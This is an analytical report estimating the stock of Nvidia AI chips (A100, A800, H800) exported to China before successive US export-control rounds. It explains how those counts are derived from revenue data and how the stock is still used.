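# AI chips exported before export controls took effect: how many there are, how long they last and how much they matter

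## What the export rules left in place, and how chips abroad are counted

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once, chiefly the matrix multiplications used to train AI models and to run them for users, which is called inference. The American company Nvidia supplies most of the world's AI computing power and calls its chips graphics processing units, or GPUs. A single chip sells for about $10,000 to more than $40,000. Buyers typically mount eight or more in a server and link the servers into clusters.

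Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China and a number of other countries through several control rounds, each a set of rules known by its date. Each round applied only to later shipments, so customers kept the chips they already had. The pre-control stock consists of chips that sellers lawfully exported to a destination before a rule restricted them there, including chips sold between rounds. In China the stock is mainly four Nvidia models, the A100, A800, H800 and H20. Nvidia does not publish consistent unit sales by model and country, so figures for the size of the stock are estimates, most of them derived from the company's revenue.

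### Why a delivered chip stays in use

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Department of Commerce, administers the export controls. Its regulations apply to particular events, including exports, which are shipments of items out of the United States. BIS's *Guidance on reexports* (2015) describes two more: the reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another, and the in-country transfer, a handover from one person to another within a single foreign country. The regulation itself, *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), defines transfers more broadly, to include a change of either end user or end use.

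A license requirement applies when someone wants to export, reexport or transfer chips. Suppose a cloud company in Shanghai took delivery of A100s in 2021 and still runs them in the same data center for the same work. It is doing none of these things, so it needs no new license to keep using them.

The chips remain under American jurisdiction after they arrive, however. According to the Bureau's guidance, an item of US origin remains subject to the regulations "regardless of how many times it is reexported, transferred, or sold". If the Shanghai company sold its A100s to a neighbor in 2024, the sale would be an in-country transfer and could require a license. Separate provisions extend the regulations to certain foreign-made products of US technology, which matters because factories in Taiwan make Nvidia's advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Changes to Certain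 End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008) made clear that a company may not complete a shipment in transit once the Bureau has informed it that certain end-use or end-user controls require a license. After delivery, a new rule has little effect on a chip until someone transfers it or changes its use.

Advance notice of a rule therefore tends to increase the stock of chips that the rule leaves in place. Companies commenting on the October 2022 controls asked for longer delays before such rules took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to acquire chipmaking equipment and to stockpile parts and components for supercomputers. The 2023 rule was due to take effect on November 17, a month after it was announced. But Nvidia told investors on October 23 that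 the government had brought forward the license requirement for its A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S chips, according to Burke and Benson's timeline of the controls for the hardware outlet Gamers Nexus.

### The control rounds

| Round | What it restricted or changed | Chips it left abroad |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Sales to China of chips above limits on both arithmetic performance and the speed of links between chips, including the A100 and H100 | A100s that China had received since 2020, and a few comparable AMD chips |
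| October 2023 | Dropped the link-speed test and added one for performance density, which caught the A800 and H800; covered more countries | A800s and H800s in China; more powerful chips in the newly covered countries |
| April 2025 | Required licenses to sell China the H20, AMD's MI308 and equivalents | H20s that China had received since early 2024, and a smaller number of MI308s |
| January 2026 | Allowed licensed sales to China of chips up to the level of the H200 | No new pre-control stock; H200s arrive only under license |
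| November 2026 | Sales to third countries | Chips that operators there had already installed |

The October 2022 round began with a letter on August 26, in which the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the A100 and H100 to China, including Hong Kong. The rules published on October 7 made this requirement general. However, Burke and Benson note that Nvidia could still make exports to support American customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023, and fill orders for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 1, 2023.

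Nvidia responded to each tightening with a chip for China altered to fall below the limits then in force. Reuters reported the A800, a version of the A100, in November 2022. The H800, a version of the H100, had followed by March 2023, and the H20 was ready in February 2024. Nvidia sold each model lawfully until a later round of controls restricted it. Each interval between rounds therefore has its own model or pair of models, which makes the stock in China easier to date than most stocks of computer hardware.

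The table omits the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped the number of advanced chips that many countries could import, with exemptions for 18 allies. On May 7, 2025, eight days before the rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would not implement it. The rule therefore created no pre-control stock, though it may have affected when buyers placed orders in the months when they expected it to take effect.

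### Units of measurement

US rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP). This is a chip's peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, meaning the number of binary digits in the numbers on which the chip calculates. Chips can usually perform more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication offsets that advantage. An A100 reaches 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 312 trillion 16-bit ones, and its TPP is 4,992 either way:

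624 × 8 = 312 × 16 = 4,992

The October 2023 rule replaced an earlier measure, "bits x TOPS", with TPP, which the law firm Baker McKenzie says made the criteria clearer. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which the A100 exceeds by 4 percent. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it crossed the performance limit and had fast links to other chips. The A800 had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 but slower links, so it didn't need a license. JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls* explains that the 2023 rule removed link speed from the test, so the A800's performance alone was enough to require one.

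That rule also added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without it, a buyer could have matched a restricted chip's computing power by combining smaller chips. According to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily, the rule's lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia designed the H20 to fall outside these limits. Its TPP is 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is below 3.2.

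TPP determines whether a chip needs a license. For adding up a stock of different chips, analysts more often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), which expresses each chip as a fraction or multiple of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public dataset from a research institute that tracks AI, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of an H100. The online reference *Hardware Assumptions and Units* puts the H100's figure at about 1,979 trillion. For the A100 the conversion is:

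624 / 1,979 = 0.315 H100e

A cluster of 10,000 A100s has the nominal computing power of 3,150 H100s. The H20's TPP of 2,368 corresponds to 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 0.15 H100e.

Both figures in such a division have to be "dense" ones. Some manufacturers advertise "sparse" performance, which assumes the chip can skip part of the calculation because many of the numbers are zero. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) warns that this technique tends to reduce a model's accuracy and complicates training. On Nvidia's chips the sparse figure is double the dense one, so mixing the two makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

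H100e measures a chip's rated arithmetic speed. Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy, but justifies using 8-bit operations by noting that other bit lengths usually give similar ratios. The A100, for example, also comes to 0.315 H100e on 16-bit figures (312 against 989). The unit works less well for chips with an unusual balance of arithmetic and memory. During inference a chip spends much of its time fetching data from memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory while reducing its arithmetic speed. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis by the China-focused newsletter ChinaTalk, describes the H20 as arguably better than a full H100 for serving models, though it counts as less than a sixth of an H100e.

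The choice of measure can also make a large difference for whole stocks of chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. H100e remains the common unit because nearly all published counts use it, but a total in H100e is a poor guide to how many users a stock of H20s could serve.

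### Estimating chip sales from revenue

Most public counts of Nvidia chips in China rely on one method and largely on one dataset. ChinaTalk, for instance, takes its numbers for lawful Nvidia sales from Epoch AI, so agreement between the two on those chips does not independently confirm the count. The method starts with revenue because listed companies must report it but do not have to report units sold.

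Epoch AI starts with Nvidia's data center revenue and keeps only the part Nvidia labels "compute", which excludes networking equipment. Compute revenue rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $102.3 billion in the year ending January 2025. The first figure is partly an estimate because Nvidia did not yet publish the split. A little of this revenue comes from software and cloud services, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95 to 99 percent.

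The next step divides each quarter's revenue among chip models. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives hint at the split in earnings calls. For example, they described H100 revenue as "much higher" than A100 revenue by January 2023, and said that Blackwell, the generation after the H100, made up nearly 70 percent of data center compute revenue in the spring of 2025. From such remarks, Epoch AI infers that the H100 and its successor the H200, which make up most of the Hopper generation, brought in about 80 percent of compute revenue in 2023 and 2024. When there is little evidence about a minor product, the model sets its share to zero, as it does for the L40, a cheaper data center chip.

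Dividing a model's revenue by its price then gives the number of chips sold. Prices come from press reports, analysts and occasional remarks by executives. Epoch AI uses $10,000 to $15,000 for the A100, $25,000 to $35,000 for the H800, and $10,000 to $15,000 for the H20 in 2024. Nvidia sells some chips inside complete servers, whose other parts inflate the revenue per chip. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs about 38 percent more than the chips in it. The effect on Nvidia's average revenue per chip is much smaller, because most buyers get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro. Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this effect.

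A rough calculation for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 starts with $102.3 billion in compute revenue. If 97 percent of that was hardware and 80 percent of the hardware was Hopper, Hopper revenue was $79.4 billion. That would be 2.8 million chips at $28,200 each, the midpoint that Epoch AI uses for 2024. It would be 3.2 million chips at $25,000 or 2.5 million at $32,000, the ends of Epoch AI's price range for that year. Epoch AI's full model gives about 2.7 million for calendar 2024.

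Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to estimate ranges for its results. It runs the calculation many times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible values, then reports the interval that contains the middle 90 percent of outcomes. The top of most of these intervals is about twice the bottom. The last digits of a published count such as 121,077 A800s come from the arithmetic, and nobody knows the real number that precisely.

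Epoch AI makes further assumptions to estimate how many chips went to China, and explains them in the methodology of a companion dataset on chip ownership. It counts all China-specific chips as sold in China, which is a small simplification because Nvidia sold about $500 million worth of H20s to a customer elsewhere. Nvidia has apparently never published separate revenue for the A800 and H800, so Epoch AI estimates their sales from China's share of Nvidia's data center revenue while they were on sale, which was about 19 percent. The A100 was sold globally, and Epoch AI judges that Chinese customers bought between 10 and 20 percent of the total, a range that alone makes the high estimate twice the low one.

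### Comparison with Nvidia's own figures

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China through October 2025 for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. His figures allowed a rare test of the method. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million for the same chips and period, about 8 percent more. The two figures are compatible if Huang rounded to the nearest million.

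The dollar amounts fit less well. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper, a quarter more than Huang's total. At $25,000 per chip, that would be 5 million chips. The model's count is near 4 million only because Epoch AI assumes an average price closer to $30,000. Epoch AI offers several explanations for the gap, including server parts and software counted in the revenue, sales of the L40, and an error in the split between chip generations. The Blackwell figures lend some support to an error in the split. Huang's presentation gave 6 million for Blackwell, but it counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so the number of chips was 3 million. The model has 2.54 million, about 15 percent fewer. Its combined total for Hopper and Blackwell is 6.84 million chips, only 2 percent below Huang's 7 million.

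The agreement also arises partly because Epoch AI raised its Hopper price ranges for 2024 and 2025 to account for Huang's disclosure as well as server revenue. In September 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 at $20,000 to $23,000. If that had been the average price for the whole year, the rough calculation above would give between 3.5 and 4 million Hopper chips in twelve months, nearly the entire number that Huang reported for three years. A revenue model that uses unadjusted press prices can evidently be off by a third or more.

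Huang's figures leave out China, so they can't be used to check estimates of the pre-control stock there directly. They do support the general method and the estimates for the H100 and H200. The counts of A800s, H800s and H20s depend on other prices and on China's share of revenue, and Nvidia has released no comparable total to check them against.

### What sales figures leave out

Sales data are a poor guide to where chips are. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware, often to a company that assembles servers for someone else. Revenue figures by country can also mislead. According to the annual report that Burke and Benson quote, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, but less than 2 percent of revenue came from goods shipped there. A delivered chip may not go into operation for weeks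 or months, and Nvidia's accounts don't record where it moves later. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs from 2023 to late 2025, by one press account. Sales data include that number, but Nvidia's own inspection of Megaspeed's sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000.

Sales data also do not show whether a chip still works. The installed base is the number of delivered chips still in working order, so it falls below cumulative sales as chips fail. Neither Epoch AI nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have failed or gone out of service. Epoch AI argues that this matters little for the world total, because sales have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of it. That argument does not apply to a stock that stopped growing in 2022 or 2023. Every A100 and H800 that entered China lawfully is now at least three years old, and a cumulative sales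 figure for them is an upper limit on how many of the chips it counts still work.

By contrast, the data's starting date makes the count too low. Epoch AI's Nvidia figures begin in 2022, but the A100 first shipped in June 2020, so about a year and a half of sales is missing. This again has almost no effect on the world total, but it considerably affects the count of the oldest pre-control chips, because the gap covers more than half of the period in which China could buy the A100 freely.

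Other ways of counting fill some of these gaps. Researchers can list data centers one by one, which establishes where chips are and how they are used, but coverage is poor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of this kind, estimates that its dataset covers 10 to 20 percent of existing AI supercomputer capacity, based on a comparison with chip production and sales. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats verified systems in China as a lower bound because so little information about Chinese installations is public. Researchers can also use customs records. In October 2026 Epoch AI published estimates, based on these records and data on domestic production, that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Customs records are an improvement on billing addresses because they track goods across borders, but they would miss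 chips shipped under a false description.

### Pre-control stock, smuggled chips, domestic chips and rented chips

Estimates of "China's compute" often combine four sources of computing power, only one of which is the stock of chips exported before the controls. The others differ in how the chips got where they are and in who could exert any control over them.

Smuggled chips reached China in breach of a rule already in force. A chip's model is sometimes enough to identify it as smuggled. The H100 was restricted for China before Nvidia began shipping it in volume, so an H100 in a Chinese data center almost certainly came through a third party. An A100 may have arrived lawfully in 2021 or illegally in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists cases of A100 smuggling among its evidence. Smuggling also distorts the sales figures for other countries. If an intermediary in Southeast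 Asia bought a server and sent it on to China, Nvidia's accounts record a sale outside China, and Huang's 4 million Hopper chips presumably include some that are now in China. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Chinese-designed chips, chiefly Huawei's Ascend series, are not part of the pre-control stock because they were never exported to China. Counting them requires different evidence. Epoch AI combines outside analysts' volume estimates for Huawei, and for the smaller firm Cambricon it uses an annual report that discloses units sold. Converting these chips to H100e is harder than converting Nvidia's because the published specifications conflict. Different reports of the specifications for Cambricon's Siyuan 590 imply values from 0.26 to 0.35 H100e, and Epoch AI uses the lowest.

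Chinese customers rent chips in data centers outside China and use them over a network. ChinaTalk's median estimate for this remote access is about 1 million H100e, with wide error bars. It adds these to the chips inside China because it is measuring how much computing power Chinese companies can use. A count of exported hardware should instead assign each chip to the country where it is installed. A chip in Malaysia belongs to Malaysia's installed base no matter who rents it, and it is part of the pre-control stock there if it arrived before a rule restricted sales to Malaysia. The same chip can correctly appear in both totals, but adding them together would count it twice.

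## A100s sold to China before October 2022

Nvidia was already shipping the A100 when it announced the chip on May 14, 2020. For a little over two years, it could sell the chip to most Chinese customers without a license. The main exceptions were companies under separate restrictions. Huawei, for example, had been on the US Entity List since May 2019, according to Burke and Benson. Exporters need a license to send American goods to organizations on that list.

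### The letter of August 2022

Unrestricted sales ended on August 26, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security sent Nvidia an "is informed" letter. Such a letter lets the Bureau require one company to get a license without first publishing a rule. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) noted that the Bureau rarely uses these letters, and said the authority for this one came from a provision on military end uses and end users.

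According to Nvidia's quarterly report, the requirement took effect immediately. It extended to systems containing an A100 or H100, to any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both performance and link speed, and to technology for supporting or developing such chips. It also applied to Russia, where Nvidia said it had no customers.

The letter applied only to Nvidia, so the government sent a separate one to AMD, Nvidia's competitor. The October 7 rules then extended the requirement to all exporters. In the six weeks between the letter to Nvidia and the rules, a distributor outside China with A100s in stock could arguably still ship them to China.

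### Deliveries authorized after the letter

On September 1, 2022, Nvidia told investors that the US government had authorized some activities to continue. According to the filing, which Burke and Benson quote, Nvidia could support American A100 customers until March 1, 2023, and fulfill orders through Hong Kong until September 1, 2023. The filing also lists exports, reexports and in-country transfers needed to develop the H100, and gives no end date for them.

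Even with the year-long Hong Kong authorization, Nvidia still needed a license to sell these chips to customers in China, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* explained. TechTarget understood the authorization to mean that Nvidia could ship from Hong Kong to customers outside China. Nvidia would have needed permission for this because the letter treated Hong Kong as part of China.

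The authorization for American customers may have allowed a few more A100s into China. The Taipei Times (2022) said it covered US customers in China, so an American company with servers in Shanghai could presumably have received replacements until March 2023. Individual licenses probably added none, since Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in February 2024 that the government had not granted the company a license to ship restricted products to China (Fortune 2024).

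Nvidia's lawful supply of A100s to Chinese customers effectively stopped on August 26, 2022, rather than in October. Its *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results*, from November 2022, reported that sales of alternative products to China had largely made up for the lost revenue.

### Why the count is uncertain

ChinaTalk estimates that China bought 197,789 A100s before the controls, equal to 62,363 H100e. It also counts about 3,000 of AMD's comparable MI250X chips, equal to 582 H100e. These conversions use 8-bit performance, which puts the MI250X at a disadvantage because it is no faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. Using 16-bit performance, the same chips would equal about 1,160 H100e, still less than 2 percent of the A100 total.

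ChinaTalk is less confident in these two numbers than in its counts of the chips Nvidia later made for China. Nvidia sold both chips worldwide, so an analyst has to estimate total sales as well as China's share.

Nvidia's filings give only a rough idea of the share of A100s sold to China. In the six months to July 2022, Nvidia billed customers in China and Hong Kong for $3.7 billion, or 25 percent of its revenue. That share was 23 percent in the first nine months of its 2021 fiscal year and 27 percent in the same months a year later. But these figures cover all of Nvidia's products, including gaming cards. They are also based on billing address, which can differ from where the chips end up, as with the misleading figures for Singapore.

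China's share of data center revenue alone had been as high as a quarter, according to Fortune. That revenue still includes networking equipment and cheaper chips, which Chinese customers may have bought in different proportions from everyone else. Epoch AI assumes a share of 10 to 20 percent for the A100, which is lower than any of these shares.

China's share also changed over time. Nvidia reported that in the spring of 2022, its sales to China's largest cloud and internet companies fell by more than its sales to their North American counterparts grew. In the autumn it took a $702 million charge for excess inventory, which the *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2023 Results* attributed largely to lower data center demand in China. Applying the 2021 share to 2022 would therefore probably overstate Chinese purchases that year.

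When the letter announcing the new export requirement arrived, Nvidia said its forecast for the quarter ending in October 2022 included about $400 million in potential sales to China that the requirement might affect. If all of those sales had been A100s at $10,000 to $15,000 each, they would have come to 27,000 to 40,000 chips. The true number was probably lower, since some of the money would have paid for complete systems or early H100s.

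### Which years the estimate covers

ChinaTalk says its figure of 197,789 covers the "two-year period" in which China could buy the A100. But its Nvidia figures come from Epoch AI, whose data starts in 2022. Epoch AI left out earlier years partly because it expects chips to last only about three to six years. If ChinaTalk took its figure directly from that data, the figure would cover only the last eight months of lawful sales.

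ChinaTalk's figure is too large to be the number of A100s sold to China from January to late August 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 147,645 A100s worldwide in the first quarter of 2022, with a 90 percent interval from 113,423 to 191,482. Nvidia's data center revenue rose by only about 1 percent in each of the next two quarters, so A100 sales probably stayed near that level. At that rate, Nvidia would have sold about 390,000 over the whole period. China would have had to buy half of them to reach ChinaTalk's figure, or 39 percent if sales were at the top of Epoch AI's interval. Nothing in Nvidia's disclosures suggests a share that large. Even if the $400 million forecast were all for A100s, it would imply at most about 107,000 chips over eight months.

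Nvidia's revenue allows a rough estimate of how many A100s it sold in 2020 and 2021. Its data center sales were $1.9 billion in the quarter ending in October 2020, $2.9 billion a year later, and $3.75 billion in the quarter ending in April 2022. Total data center sales from mid-May 2020 to the end of 2021 equaled a little under four quarters at the April 2022 level. If A100s made up the same share of revenue throughout, Nvidia sold about 580,000 of them in that time. This is probably too high, because the company was still selling many older data center chips in 2020.

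| Period | A100s sold worldwide | Sold to China, at 10 to 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 to December 2021 | Up to 580,000 | 58,000 to 116,000 |
| January to August 2022 | About 390,000 | 39,000 to 79,000 |
| Whole period | Up to 970,000 | 97,000 to 194,000 |

ChinaTalk's figure is slightly above the top of the range for the whole period and more than twice the top of the range for 2022. It therefore makes more sense as a count from 2020, as ChinaTalk's wording implies, and adding another year and a half of sales to it would count many chips twice. The figure could also be too high, for instance if someone applied China's share to worldwide sales that included A100s sold after the letter.

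Epoch AI's own total for China also suggests that the 2022 purchases were much smaller. Its median estimate for all official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's figures for the three later Nvidia chips add up to 378,000 H100e, which leaves 22,000 H100e, or about 69,000 A100s. The remainder falls within the table's 2022 range, though rounding in the 400,000 figure could change it substantially.

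Adding sales from 2020 and 2021 would thus more than double a count that began in 2022, but the 197,789 probably includes them already. If that figure covers only 2022, the full number would be between 255,000 and 315,000 A100s, or 80,000 to 99,000 H100e. The evidence favors a total between 100,000 and 200,000 A100s, with ChinaTalk's estimate at the high end. ChinaTalk says that uncertainty about A100 sales accounts for most of the range in its estimate of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for all lawful foreign purchases.

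### High-Flyer's cluster

The best-documented Chinese owner of A100s is High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou that trades using mathematical models. In 2021 it began building a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2, with a budget of 1 billion yuan, then about $155 million. Engineers from DeepSeek, the AI company High-Flyer founded in 2023, described the cluster in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). The cluster had 10,000 A100s, about 5 percent of ChinaTalk's count of A100s in China.

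High-Flyer bought the version of the A100 that plugs into a standard server slot, not the version in Nvidia's own DGX servers, which has faster links between chips. Its engineers wrote software to manage the traffic between chips and reported performance close to that of Nvidia's system at half the cost and with 40 percent less energy. If the entire budget went into those 10,000 chips and the equipment around them, High-Flyer spent about $15,500 per chip, which is consistent with the price range Epoch AI uses for the A100 alone.

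The fund built the cluster to develop trading models, and DeepSeek later used A100s for language models. It trained DeepSeek-Coder, a family of programming models released in late 2023, on clusters of A100s and H800s. A100s also contributed to R1, an important reasoning model. DeepSeek trained R1 itself on H800s, but disclosed in a supplement to its 2025 *Nature* article on the model that it had used A100s to prepare for its experiments with a smaller model.

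### What A100s are used for in 2026

The A100, like the H20 but to a lesser degree, can be more useful for serving models than its H100e figure suggests. The 80-gigabyte version can read about 2 terabytes per second from memory, roughly 60 percent of the H100's rate. Typical uses in 2026 include running small and medium-sized models, adapting existing models to particular tasks, research experiments and scientific computing. Little is known about how Chinese owners divide their A100s among these uses.

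Large models are harder to run on A100s. DeepSeek released R1 in an 8-bit floating-point format that the A100's arithmetic circuits don't support. The model's 671 billion parameters take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and a server with eight A100s has 640 gigabytes of memory. Converting the parameters to a 16-bit format would double the space they need. In 2025 engineers at Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, instead published a version of R1 that uses 8-bit integers, which the A100 can process at full speed. Two of these servers are enough to run it.

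Most owners can no longer realistically train a leading model from scratch on A100s. Epoch AI estimates that a single data center in Abilene, Texas, had the equivalent of about 510,000 H100s in March 2026, eight times the rated computing power of all the A100s in ChinaTalk's count. But older chips are still in enough demand that Epoch AI assumes CoreWeave, a large American cloud company, will retire none of its capacity in 2026.

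## A800s and H800s sold to China between October 2022 and October 2023

Nvidia was producing the A800, a replacement for the A100, by the end of October 2022. Nvidia could sell the A800 and the later H800 to China without a license because their connections to other chips were slower than a limit in the October 2022 rule.

### The link-speed test

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it reached both of two limits set by the Bureau of Industry and Security. One was 4,800 on "bits x TOPS", the measure of arithmetic performance that TPP later replaced. The other was a total of 600 gigabytes per second, in both directions, across all of the chip's connections except those to memory. The rule therefore didn't restrict powerful chips with slower connections, or gaming cards, which generally have no fast links to other chips.

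Nvidia could therefore have reduced either arithmetic performance or link speed. The A100 was only 4 percent over the arithmetic limit, but the H100 scored about 15,800 and would have needed a 70 percent cut. Nvidia instead slowed NVLink, its connection between chips in the same server, which took both chips outside the controls without reducing their peak speed of AI arithmetic.

| | A100 | A800 | H100 | H800 |
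|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 624 | 624 | 1,979 | 1,979 |
| Peak 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 312 | 312 | 989 | 989 |
| TPP | 4,992 | 4,992 | 15,832 | 15,832 |
| NVLink speed, both directions (GB per second) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 400 |
| License for China under the October 2022 limits | Required | Not required | Required | Not required |

The rule also covered chips that someone could program to reach the limits, so a removable software cap would not have exempted a chip. Nvidia said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit, according to *NVIDIA A800 Data Center GPU Accelerators Are Designed For China*, an article by Mujtaba on the hardware site Wccftech.

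Nvidia also lowered the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers to comply with regulations, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers. Scientists use 64-bit arithmetic for physical simulations, but training a language model requires almost none. The cut did not affect the H800's result on the test above, which used a chip's highest score at any bit length. Nvidia may have made the cut because of the same rule's separate controls on supercomputers.

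### What slower links cost in training

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers divide it among hundreds or thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results. Chips in the same server exchange them over NVLink, and servers communicate over a slower network. Mujtaba expected the A800's slower NVLink to make it perform much worse than the A100. Zhao and colleagues called the H800's reduction in NVLink speed significant, but explained how DeepSeek worked around it when training V3, a language model released in December 2024.

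DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on NVLink. Tensor parallelism splits each matrix multiplication among several chips, which then have to combine their pieces at every layer of the model. DeepSeek relied partly on pipeline parallelism instead, in which each group of chips handles a few consecutive layers and passes on only the final result. Chips sometimes have to wait for work from the previous group, and in V3's training this waiting took about 2 seconds of each 20-second step.

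V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that many of its layers contain a large number of small sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few at a time. For each token (a word or part of a word), each of these layers selects 8 experts out of 256 and adds one that it always uses. The experts are spread over 64 chips in eight servers, so every token has to be sent between chips. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this communication would have taken about as long as the computation. The engineers wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that processes two batches of data together. The chips compute on one batch while they send the other, so most of the communication adds no time.

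Even after Nvidia's reduction, NVLink was not the slowest part of this system. An H800 can send about 160 gigabytes per second to other chips in its server, but only 50 through its network card. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, sent one copy to each server, and used NVLink to forward it to the right chips. NVLink can forward 3.2 copies in the time the network takes to deliver one:

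160 / 50 = 3.2

A token sent to eight experts on four servers needs an average of two copies per server. The H800's NVLink therefore had spare capacity, and the H100's faster NVLink would have sped up these exchanges only slightly.

For the workaround, DeepSeek assigned 20 of the H800's 132 processing units to moving data, though an H100 training the same model would also have needed some for this. Zhao and colleagues report that training ran at 39 to 44 percent of the H800's peak 16-bit speed, depending on which operations they counted. These percentages somewhat overstate how much of the chip's capacity training used, because V3 did most of its multiplications on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak speed is twice as high.

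That speed can be compared with the speed Meta achieved when it trained Llama 3.1 405B on full H100s. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training took 250 billion operations per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) puts Llama's training at 30.84 million GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, so each H100 averaged about 330 trillion useful operations per second. The same calculation gives about 390 trillion for DeepSeek's H800s. DeepSeek's rate was probably higher because it used 8-bit arithmetic, but the H800s' slower links evidently did not keep it far below Meta's.

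Much of the burden of slower links was therefore extra engineering work, and companies with less skilled engineers probably lost more performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in October 2023 that chips not covered by its original limits could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". ChinaTalk calls the A800 and H800 "barely downgraded".

Connections between chips matter more for serving a large mixture-of-experts model quickly. Zhao and colleagues calculate that the theoretical maximum speed for each user is 67 tokens per second on a system with network cards like theirs, and about 1,200 on Nvidia's later GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 chips with much faster links. An H100 cluster with the same network cards would also be limited to 67, so the H800's age limits it more here than its slower NVLink does.

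### How many reached China

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought 121,077 A800s, equal to 38,175 H100e, and 116,423 H800s. Since H100e doesn't account for link speed, each H800 counts as a full H100. Together, the two chips come to about 155,000 H100e, two and a half times ChinaTalk's figure for A100s.

ChinaTalk gives a 90 percent range for all lawful purchases combined, but not for either chip separately. Its counts depend on chip prices, and Epoch AI, whose data it used, assumes $10,000 to $15,000 for an A800 and $25,000 to $35,000 for an H800. At the midpoint prices, the counts imply sales of about $1.5 billion for the A800 and $3.4 billion for the H800. If those sales figures are right, price uncertainty alone gives a range of 99,000 to 148,000 A800s and 98,000 to 138,000 H800s.

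The sales figures are estimates. If the top of each range is about twice the bottom, as in most of Epoch AI's estimates, the true number for either chip could be roughly 85,000 to 170,000. An error in how Epoch AI divided revenue between the two chips would affect the total in H100e less than the count of each chip, because a dollar spent on either chip buys a broadly similar amount of computing power.

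### The bulk orders of 2023

Reports of large orders provide a partial check. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year. According to Malay Mail (2023), which carried the story, they had also bought $4 billion of Nvidia GPUs for delivery in 2024. Nvidia did not confirm the numbers. According to Yicai's *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*, the company said that internet and cloud companies spend billions of dollars a year on data center equipment and often order many months ahead.

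If Nvidia delivered all 100,000 A800s, ChinaTalk's count leaves only about 21,000 for all other Chinese buyers and for sales in late 2022, which seems low. The reported price was $10,000 per chip, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and at that price the same revenue would correspond to 148,000 chips. The number of A800s may therefore be higher than ChinaTalk's estimate.

Nvidia appears to have completed its 2023 orders, according to Fortune (2023), which cited the Wall Street Journal. Fortune also reported on November 1 that the company had been trying to ship some of the 2024 orders before the new rule took effect. It had little time, because the US government halted exports on October 23, six days after announcing the rule. The halt also covered the L40S, which some Chinese companies had ordered as a safeguard, according to Silicon UK's *Nvidia Shares Sink On Report Of $5bn China AI Chip Cancellations*.

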